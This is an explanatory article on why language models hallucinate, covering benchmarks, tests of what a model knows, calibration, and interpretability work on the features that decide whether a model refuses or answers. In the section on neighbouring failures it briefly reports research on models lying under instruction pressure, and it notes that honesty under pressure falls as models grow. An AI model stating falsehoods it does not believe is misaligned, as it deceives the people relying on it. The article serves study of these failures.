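# Why language models answer confidently beyond what they know, and whether separating knowledge from reasoning would help

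## What hallucination is and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. When a question goes beyond the facts a model has stored, the model often produces a specific, fluent and false answer, which researchers call a hallucination. In May 2025, for *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2002. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing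 Games", MIT, 2007. Kalai's actual dissertation was "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2001.

All three models are now well out of date, so the result doesn't show how often current ones fail. It is still a good example of hallucination because the wrong answers are so plausible. Each title would suit a computer scientist in Kalai's field, and ChatGPT even named the right university and gave a year that was off by only one.

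### How a model writes an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer made of tokens t1 to tn is therefore a product:

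P(answer | question) = P(t1 | question) × P(t2 | question, t1) × … × P(tn | question, t1, …, tn−1)

This formula gives some probability to many answers, including "I don't know" and an invented dissertation title. The loop never compares the finished sentence with a record of facts. What the model has learned about Kalai affects the answer only by making some tokens more likely than others. Because the draw is random, the same model can also contradict itself. Kalai and colleagues asked another DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday three times, each time asking it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

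Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucinations to what the model is trained to fit, not to producing text one word at a time. They note that people also speak this way, and that any system that assigns probabilities to whole documents also implies probabilities for each next word.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that set how strongly the units of its neural network affect one another. Training adjusts these weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides it into two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run huge quantities of text through the network, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues a text in the manner of its training documents. Nobody labels those documents as true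 or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the Kalai paper, points out that the model gets only examples of fluent language and has to approximate the language as a whole from them.

The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations, then reward answers that people prefer or, in areas such as mathematics and coding, that a program confirms are correct. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write a reasoning trace, which is text that works through the problem before the final answer.

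Most companies keep the details of both stages private, but the Allen Institute for AI published them for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Post-training used 45 billion, less than a hundredth as much, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). For the larger model, pretraining and some shorter phases that complete it took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Nearly all the training text, and so nearly all the model's chances to learn a fact such as the title of a dissertation, came before anyone began to teach it how an assistant should behave.

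Both stages adjust the same weights, so grammar, ways of reasoning and facts such as Einstein's birthday all end up in one set of numbers. The facts that a model can produce from the weights alone are its stored knowledge, which research papers call parametric knowledge. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the context changes from one question to the next. The context is all the text that the model receives along with the question, including earlier turns of the conversation, instructions and any documents the user has pasted in.

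An answer can therefore draw on the model's stored knowledge and on the text in its context. In closed-book answering, the model has only its stored knowledge, as in the dissertation test. In open-book answering, the context also holds a source. A product such as ChatGPT is a system built around several models. It can switch between the two kinds of answering without the user doing anything, because it can search the web and place what it finds in the context, a step called retrieval. Open-book answering helps, though Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that it has not brought accuracy to 100%.

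### Two senses of one word

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to any passage that the original document did not support, even if the passage was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, the word came to cover fluent but false statements about the world.

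"Hallucination" still has two senses. It can mean a plausible statement by a model that is false, or one that the model's source material does not support. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls the first kind factuality hallucination and the second faithfulness hallucination. The claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature would be a factuality hallucination, because Jon Fosse won it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of the second kind, in which an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a summary of the article says the regulator rejected it.

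That summary is both unfaithful to its source and false about the world, but an answer can be one without the other. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, imagine a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. A user asks where the games were held according to the document, and the model answers Paris. That answer is true but unfaithful to the document. "Mars" would have been faithful, though false. Liu and colleagues conclude that a claim about hallucination means little until its author has specified what counts as the truth (a document, a database, the world at large) and which source takes precedence when two disagree. A company that advertises 40% fewer hallucinations, for example, would need to specify both.

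Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be stated confidently to count as a hallucination. A reply such as "I'm not sure, perhaps 2002" may be wrong, but the reader can see that it needs checking. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that the word should be kept for errors without such a warning. They reviewed the papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 lead authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Many published hallucination figures therefore combine confident errors with hedged ones.

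### Neighbouring failures

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as stating something one believes to be false with the intent that the listener accept it. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. A model lies if, for example, it correctly puts the US poverty rate in 2020 above 5% when asked neutrally, then writes the opposite in a press statement because its instructions reward that. As far as anyone can tell, the chatbots that invented titles for Kalai's dissertation had no better answer that they were withholding. The two failures also respond differently to scale. Across 27 models, factual accuracy tended to rise with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60).

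A hallucination has to be plausible, which excludes nonsense such as "Dissertation the of seven Harvard." Such strings would mislead nobody, and current models rarely produce them.

Outdated facts are harder to classify. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training text ends in September 2023. Asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo, although Paris had hosted the games since. This is a hallucination under a strict reading of the first definition, but Bang and colleagues exclude it because the answer agrees with everything in the training text. The exclusion makes practical sense, since the model invented nothing and newer information would correct the answer. They contrast this with a model that describes the unusual collection of novels at a Hong Kong bookshop that has never existed.

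Calculation errors are different again, because no fact is missing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and other chatbots answered as high as 7, although the word has only one D. This happens partly because the model receives the word as chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K. A related model that spells the word out in a reasoning trace counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues classify this error as hallucination because it contradicts the user's prompt. Better reasoning can fix it, but can't recover a fact the model never stored, such as a dissertation title.

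### Right, wrong and abstained

A model given a closed-book question with one correct answer can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, for instance by saying "I don't know". OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) presented a test of short factual questions, with answers graded in these three categories. The test's aim is for a model to give as many correct answers and as few incorrect ones as possible.

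Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. Model B gets 55 right and 45 wrong, and never abstains. B's accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is 55%, compared with 50% for A, but B also gives 4.5 times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model failed to get right, A answered 20% wrongly (10 of 50) and B answered 100% wrongly (45 of 45).

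Real models can differ by nearly as much. The last two rows below give OpenAI's figures from a comparison of two of its own models on SimpleQA. The final column is calculated from the counts.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 50% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| B (invented) | 55% | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
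| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. Most tests of language models report accuracy alone, which gives developers a reason to prefer a model that guesses.

"Hallucination rate" can refer to either of two columns in this table. OpenAI uses it for the wrong answers as a share of all questions, 26% and 75% here. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use it for the last column:

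hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + abstained)

Their test has 6,000 difficult questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and adds a fourth grade, "partly correct", for answers that are nearly complete. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as an abstention. The models have no documents or tools, and are told that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. In November 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 39% accuracy, level with the best, and had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, reached only 16% accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 26%. GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 false answers per 100 questions, and Haiku about 22.

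Scores have since risen a great deal. Jackson and colleagues also compute a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and the best model in 2025 scored 4.8. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions which had become too easy, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12 questions in every 100, more than half of the 21 it did not answer correctly. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by the very small LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A model can therefore have a low rate without knowing much, and one that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%.

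A model can therefore give fewer false answers by storing more facts or by abstaining when it lacks them. Recent gains in accuracy show how much storing more facts can help, but no model can store everything, and better reasoning does not supply the missing facts. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3.1 Think, which was trained to reason at length, scored 96.2 on a test of competition mathematics, while its predecessor Olmo 2 scored 49.2. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the newer model scored 30.9 and the older one 37.2. These results suggest that reasoning and factual recall can improve independently, though the two models differ in too many ways to prove that facts and reasoning occupy separate places in the weights. This leaves the questions of why language models answer confidently beyond what they know, and whether the false answers would stop if developers could separate the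 stored facts from the reasoning.

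## What it means for a model to know a fact

Whether a model has answered beyond its knowledge depends on what counts as knowing. Philosophers disagree about this even for people, and *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) works out how five philosophical definitions would apply to language models. Sartwell treats knowledge as true belief that fits with the believer's other beliefs. Nozick adds that the believer needs a justification. Zagzebski requires the belief to come from aiming at the truth, and Austin requires it to support correct predictions about related matters. Williamson regards knowledge as too basic to define in other terms. Sartwell and Nozick both exclude lucky guesses, Sartwell because a guess isn't a belief and Nozick because nothing justifies it.

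Most research on models has used a looser definition, under which a model counts as knowing the capital of Germany if it completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". Fierro and colleagues point out that the same model may answer "Hamburg" when the sentence is reworded.

### Four tests of knowing

The simplest test is to ask once and grade the answer, as SimpleQA does. A stricter test requires correct answers to every rewording of the question.

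A more lenient test makes use of the random draw that picks each token. Researchers sample many answers to the same question and count the fact as known if any of them is right. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ on each try, then over T questions

pass@k = (1/T) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model that gets a fact right only 2% of the time has a pass@100 of 87% on that fact.

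The last test looks inside the network, at the numbers it computes while processing a question together with a proposed answer. If those numbers are enough to rank the right answer above the wrong ones, the fact counts as known, whatever the model writes. The four tests disagree on hard cases:

| Test | Does a lucky guess count? | Does a fact recalled in one phrasing only count? | Does a fact stored but never produced count? |
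|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Yes | Only if the tester uses that phrasing | No |
| Correct answers to every phrasing | Rarely | No | No |
| A correct answer somewhere in k samples | Yes, if k is large enough | Sometimes | No |
| An internal signal that ranks the right answer first | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |

### Lucky guesses and lucky phrasings

Suppose a model has stored nothing about Adam Kalai's birthday and picks a day of the year at random each time it is asked. A single answer is right 0.3% of the time, but the chance of at least one right answer is 24% in 100 tries (pass@100) and 94% in 1,000 (pass@1,000). *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect in a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 tries per problem, a fairly small model solved all of them.

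Cover@τ is the share of questions that a model gets right at least a fraction τ of the time. An erratic model might be right half the time on every question, while a steady model is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both have an accuracy of 50%. Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is right, is 99.9% for the erratic model and 50% for the steady one. At τ = 0.8, the erratic model's Cover@τ is 0% and the steady model's is 50%. Pass@k is therefore a poor measure of knowledge unless the answer is hard to guess, like the name of a stranger's spouse.

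Wording can also make a model look more or less knowledgeable than it is. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded versions of the same questions, with random sampling turned off so that only the wording varied. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original questions and 38.4% when each question was graded by its most common result across rewordings. Yet these two grades differed on 14% of questions, and on 30% the rewordings did not all receive the same grade. On some tests, counting a question as known if any wording produced a correct answer would have added about 30 percentage points to a model's score.

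Faghih and colleagues conclude that models often hold knowledge they can retrieve only under some wordings. Their SimpleQA results are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a grade also changes when a model switches between a wrong answer and an abstention. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.0% on both the original questions and the rewordings, but its grade changed in this way on 9% of questions. Extra wordings also give a model more chances to guess. When Qwen3-8B wrote its own rewordings before answering, its correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0% and its wrong answers from 48.3% to 76.3%.

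### Facts a model stores but never produces

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether a model can hold a fact that it practically never writes. They collect many candidate answers to a question, score each one, and compare every right answer with every wrong one:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

A model knows the answer perfectly when K = 1. The scores can come from the model's output, such as the probability that it writes the answer, or that it writes "True" when a researcher asks whether the answer is correct. They can also come from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal numbers to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the probe yields a higher K than any score based on the output, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

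The experiments used three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the model generated 1,000 answers, and the right one was added if it was missing. The probe gave a higher K in every comparison, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

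One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never wrote the full answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of four wrong answers.

A probe can mislead because it learns whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its training examples. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a very small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model said yes every time, so it was right on exactly half. A probe ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 96% of the time. The model's output probabilities for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time, so the probe revealed little knowledge that they didn't. The model was too inclined to say yes,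 and moving the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy to 81%. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's advantage over the output probabilities fell below one percentage point.

That cut-off problem doesn't undermine *Inside-Out*, which compares rankings and already allows for the output probabilities. But Villuri and colleagues also found that ten features of the visible text predicted the correctness of free-form answers at least as well as probes did. The probe in *Inside-Out* might likewise have learned what a correct manufacturer's name tends to look like. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) also cites research in which a predictor trained on several models' past answers did about as well as probes made for one model. The 40% gap may therefore overstate how much these models had stored.

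In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let each model finish, instead of using probes. On questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Giving the models a random first token lowered accuracy.

The cue gives away part of the answer, so a correct completion doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. To test whether it had, Sok and colleagues compared correct openings with wrong ones of the same type that the model had rated equally likely. Models continued the correct openings more confidently, which suggests that they had stored something about the answer. That stored information would be hard to use in practice. When the researchers tried different first letters without knowing the answer, they gained little because the models rated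 their own wrong openings higher.

### How reasoning helps recall

A reasoning trace can help a model recall some facts that it otherwise fails to produce. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with reasoning switched on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference must come from how the model uses the weights. The effect is surprising on simple questions such as "Who is the author of this book?", because they have no steps to work through, as algebra problems do.

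The researchers used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which are built from templates such as "Who is [X] married to?". With web search off, they sampled 100 answers per question with reasoning and 100 without. Reasoning raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, for all three models on both sets, and the advantage often grew with k. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k nearly doubled. If reasoning had only raised the probability of correct answers that were already fairly likely, repeated sampling without it should have closed the gap.

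Every EntityQuestions template needs only one step, as do 903 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions. Reasoning did not clearly help more on the other 97, which need more than one step, though such a small group allows only a rough comparison. Breaking questions into parts therefore explains little of the gain from reasoning.

Part of the explanation is that the network does a round of calculation for every token, so a longer trace allows more computation before the answer. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think.", repeated until the filler was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 0.206 without reasoning and 0.262 with the filler. On EntityQuestions, the filler lifted it from 0.457 to 0.554. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the reasoning mode alone doesn't account for the gain. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with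 the length of the filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

The model scored 0.279 and 0.569 on nearly the same questions with its real reasoning traces. Meaningless filler therefore produced most of the improvement for a single answer, but no amount of filler matched real reasoning across many samples.

The rest comes largely from recalling related facts, which Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. To test whether such facts help by themselves, the researchers extracted them from the traces, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and supplied the remaining facts to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k and worked much better than meaningless text of similar length.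 In the Nepal example, the model named the tenth king when given the first nine, but named the seventh when given filler.

But the model recalls these facts from its own weights, and some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact separately by running Gemini 2.5 Flash again with web search on. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces whose facts were all true ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one invented fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

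Some of this difference arises because hard questions cause both invented facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared traces for the same question, and plotted the success rate with invented facts against the rate without them. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, compared with an expected slope of 1 if invented facts made no difference. This supports a modest link within questions. However, some of the rates rest on as few as ten traces, and such noise also flattens a fitted line. The comparison also can't show that the invented fact caused the wrong answer, since one faulty association could produce both.

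Training can improve recall of this kind. Developers mostly reward reasoning on tasks such as mathematics. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that models trained this way don't reason about facts as well as they could, since telling them to think step by step improved their recall but not their mathematics. Rewarding correct answers to TriviaQA questions then raised scores on that test by 9.9%, but scores on SimpleQA by only 0.6%, which may mean that better reasoning does little for very obscure facts.

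### Facts recalled but not applied

A model can also recall each of the facts it needs when asked, yet fail to use them. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive detail. A simplified example describes a physicist who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and gives Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the choices. The detail rules out Einstein, but a model may still choose him because he is so strongly associated with relativity. The researchers also asked about the decisive detail separately for each scientist.

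Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little reasoning, answered both separate questions correctly in 76% of cases, but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 61% of its errors. More reasoning cut its overall error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but barely lowered GPT-5.2's and slightly raised Gemini's. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

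Errors like these count against the idea that every false answer reflects a missing fact. They don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use, because Hu and colleagues designed the questions to provoke it. Gemini also helped write the questions, so its low error rate is hard to compare with the other models' rates.

### Three ways to lie outside a model's knowledge

A model may not know a fact because it never appeared in the training text, such as the contents of a private diary or the result of an election held after the text was collected. The model can sometimes infer such a fact from others it knows, but otherwise reasoning cannot recover it.

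The training text may also have contained the fact too rarely for the model to store it. How rare is too rare depends partly on the model's size. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights failed to store 85% of them, while the version with 27 billion failed to store 23%.

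Finally, a model may have stored the fact but fail to retrieve it. To detect this, Calderon and colleagues gave each model the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two in each direction. A model might correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig, but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

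By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not reliably recall about a quarter to a third of them. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it could recall only 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 85% from the most-visited.

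These figures probably exaggerate the difference between storage and recall, because a fact counts as stored after one success out of two, but as known only after four out of four. The passage may also help a model guess. And models are unusually likely to have stored facts from Wikipedia, since developers tend to include it in training, so the results don't mean that models have stored 95% of everything people ask about. Still, the strongest models clearly hold many facts that they can't produce on demand.

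Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of those they had apparently not stored. This makes knowledge harder to separate from reasoning, because recall depends on both. If two models stored the same facts, the one that reasoned better would answer more questions correctly. A developer who wants to remove facts and keep reasoning would also have to decide what to do about recall.

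## How a model senses what it knows, and how sure it sounds

Missing facts would do little harm if a model abstained whenever it didn't know the answer. To do this, the model would need an internal signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't, and its behaviour would have to depend on that signal. Researchers have found such signals in many models, including some that never abstain.

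### Three things called confidence

Researchers use "confidence" to mean the probability a model assigns to an answer, an internal signal, or the certainty of the model's wording. The internal signal is a pattern in the numbers the network computes that indicates whether the model can answer, and it is often present before the answer begins. The wording can range from a flat assertion to "probably" or "I'm 90% sure".

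A model's internal signal of whether it knows something, the probability it gives an answer, and how sure it sounds can disagree. When DeepSeek gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, it probably gave no single date a high probability, since a likely date would have come up more than once. Yet it presented each date as its answer. Its internal signal could have indicated either that it knew the birthday or that it didn't, for example if Kalai's name was familiar but the date was missing.

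A model can also give high probabilities to its words when it says it doesn't know the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports this for refusals by the small model Qwen3-1.7B. A high probability for a piece of text therefore doesn't always mean that the model knows the fact.

### How to measure calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every level of confidence p. A model that gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 of them right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

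Now suppose it gives another 100 answers with 50% confidence and gets 60 right, so that it is underconfident by 10 points on these. Over all 200 answers, its average confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 65%. The overall gap is only 5 points, because the two errors partly cancel. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the sizes of the gaps:

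ECE = Σ (share of answers in group b) × |average confidence in b − accuracy in b|

In this example, ECE is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15 points, or 0.15.

A calibrated model may still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 70% of the time and states 70% confidence for everything, its ECE is zero, but a user learns nothing about which answers to check. The Brier score takes account of both qualities. It compares each confidence pᵢ with the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

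Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better. The 100 answers given with 90% confidence, of which 70 were right, score 0.25. They would score 0.21 if the model had given them all 70% confidence, and 0 if it had given 100% to the right answers and 0% to the others.

OpenAI reported in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made it less so. It measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it assigned an average probability of 96%. GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of answers with a similar probability.

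*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why post-training can damage calibration. Pretraining favours accurate probabilities. If a token comes next in 30% of similar texts, a model scores best by giving it a probability of 30%. Some methods of training on human preferences do not favour accurate probabilities in this way. The base version of Mistral 7B and a version trained on sample conversations were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences.

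These tests used free-form answers and counted different wordings with the same meaning as one answer. Even base models with a billion weights or fewer were well calibrated, so a model can store few facts and still give suitably low probabilities to its guesses. Kalai and colleagues use calibration as a premise in their proof that base models make errors.

Assistant models can keep much of this information in a distorted form. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. They had to flatten its probabilities heavily, dividing the underlying scores by 4.1, to match them to its accuracy. But a randomly chosen right answer still had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. Many companies don't reveal these probabilities for their newest models,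 so tests of those models usually ask them to state their confidence.

### The familiar-name circuit

The most detailed account of an internal signal comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. They broke its internal activity into features, patterns that each respond to something recognizable, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They then traced how features strengthen or suppress one another, and tested the connections by turning features up or down.

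Without the format of a conversation, the model behaved like a base model. It continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a plausible guess about an unknown name. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologized and replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference as follows:

1. The conversation format activates "can't answer" features, which push the model to begin an apology. Refusal is therefore the default.
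2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. The word "sport" activates features that push the model to name one. For Batkin, the push towards an apology is stronger.
4. For a famous name such as Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

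The circuit can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is missing. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and helped suppress the refusal. The model then produced a plausible title. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined to name a paper.

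By changing the strength of the "known" features, Lindsey and colleagues could switch invention on and off:

| Question | Usual response | Change to "known" features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthened | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthened | Invents an answer |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Weakened | Sometimes a word such as "Underspecified" |
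| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names someone else's paper | Weakened | Declines |

The changes had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. The account also predicts that strengthening the "unknown name" features would make the model refuse the question about Jordan, but it did not. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also studied too few examples to estimate what share of hallucinations arise this way.

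Earlier work on Google's Gemma 2 supports the main idea. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) found directions in the network's internal numbers that indicate whether the model recognizes a name. Adding such a direction to those numbers while the model runs, a method called steering, could make it refuse questions about known names or invent details about unknown ones. Although the directions came from the base model, steering along them also changed refusals in the chat version. This suggests that a model learns to recognize names in pretraining and that post-training then links recognition to refusal.

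### Familiar names in newer models

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) repeated the steering test on Gemma-4-12B. The questions, in Polish, asked who 42 well-known, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes were. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about the well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" cut refusals about the others from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented athletes. Random changes of the same size never caused a refusal and often turned the text into nonsense.

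Brzezinka also tested 12 models from four families on 1,440 real and invented names. In the largest model of each family, a probe scored a real name above an invented one 86–93% of the time. Spelling may explain some of this, since a classifier that saw only the names' letters reached up to 79%. Still, all four of these models seem to carry some information about whether a name is real.

Only Gemma acted on it, refusing 52–64% of questions about real people but only 3% of those about cities, which suggests a specific caution about biographies. The largest Qwen3 model and the largest models from Bielik and PLLuM, two families adapted to Polish, never refused in 1,600 answers each. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split in a panel of models asked about obscure people. Some mostly declined, while others always wrote a confident biography.

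A model that used its sense of familiarity would still make errors like the one about Karpathy. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Bielik models questions about 42 famous Polish athletes and sampled five answers to each. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, internal signals separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Yet that model did not get all five answers right for any athlete, while the largest, with 11 billion weights, got all five right for 19. The small models often identified the athlete and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

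The strict grading failed some answers only because they were cut short. A more lenient grader passed 6 athletes for the smallest model and 33 for the largest, which still leaves a wide gap between recognizing a name and knowing the facts. Across 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the four models refused twice and hedged once.

### Whether a model uses what a probe can read

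A probe's success does not show that the model uses the same information. As with the probes for hidden knowledge, the probe may also be picking up cues in the visible text. A model trained on text from 2024 probably cannot answer a question about 2026, for instance, and a probe could learn to detect the year.

Kazei checked for this by comparing probes with classifiers that saw only features of the question, such as its words, length and topic. Both had to predict whether a small model would refuse or give a false answer. The probe beat the best of these classifiers by 7 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B and by 16 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the advantage was only 2 points, which could be noise.

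The probes were less useful for predicting whether Qwen would answer correctly, gaining at most 3 points, compared with 21–25 points for Llama on two standard question sets. One possible reason is that Llama 3's post-training included refusals written for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly.

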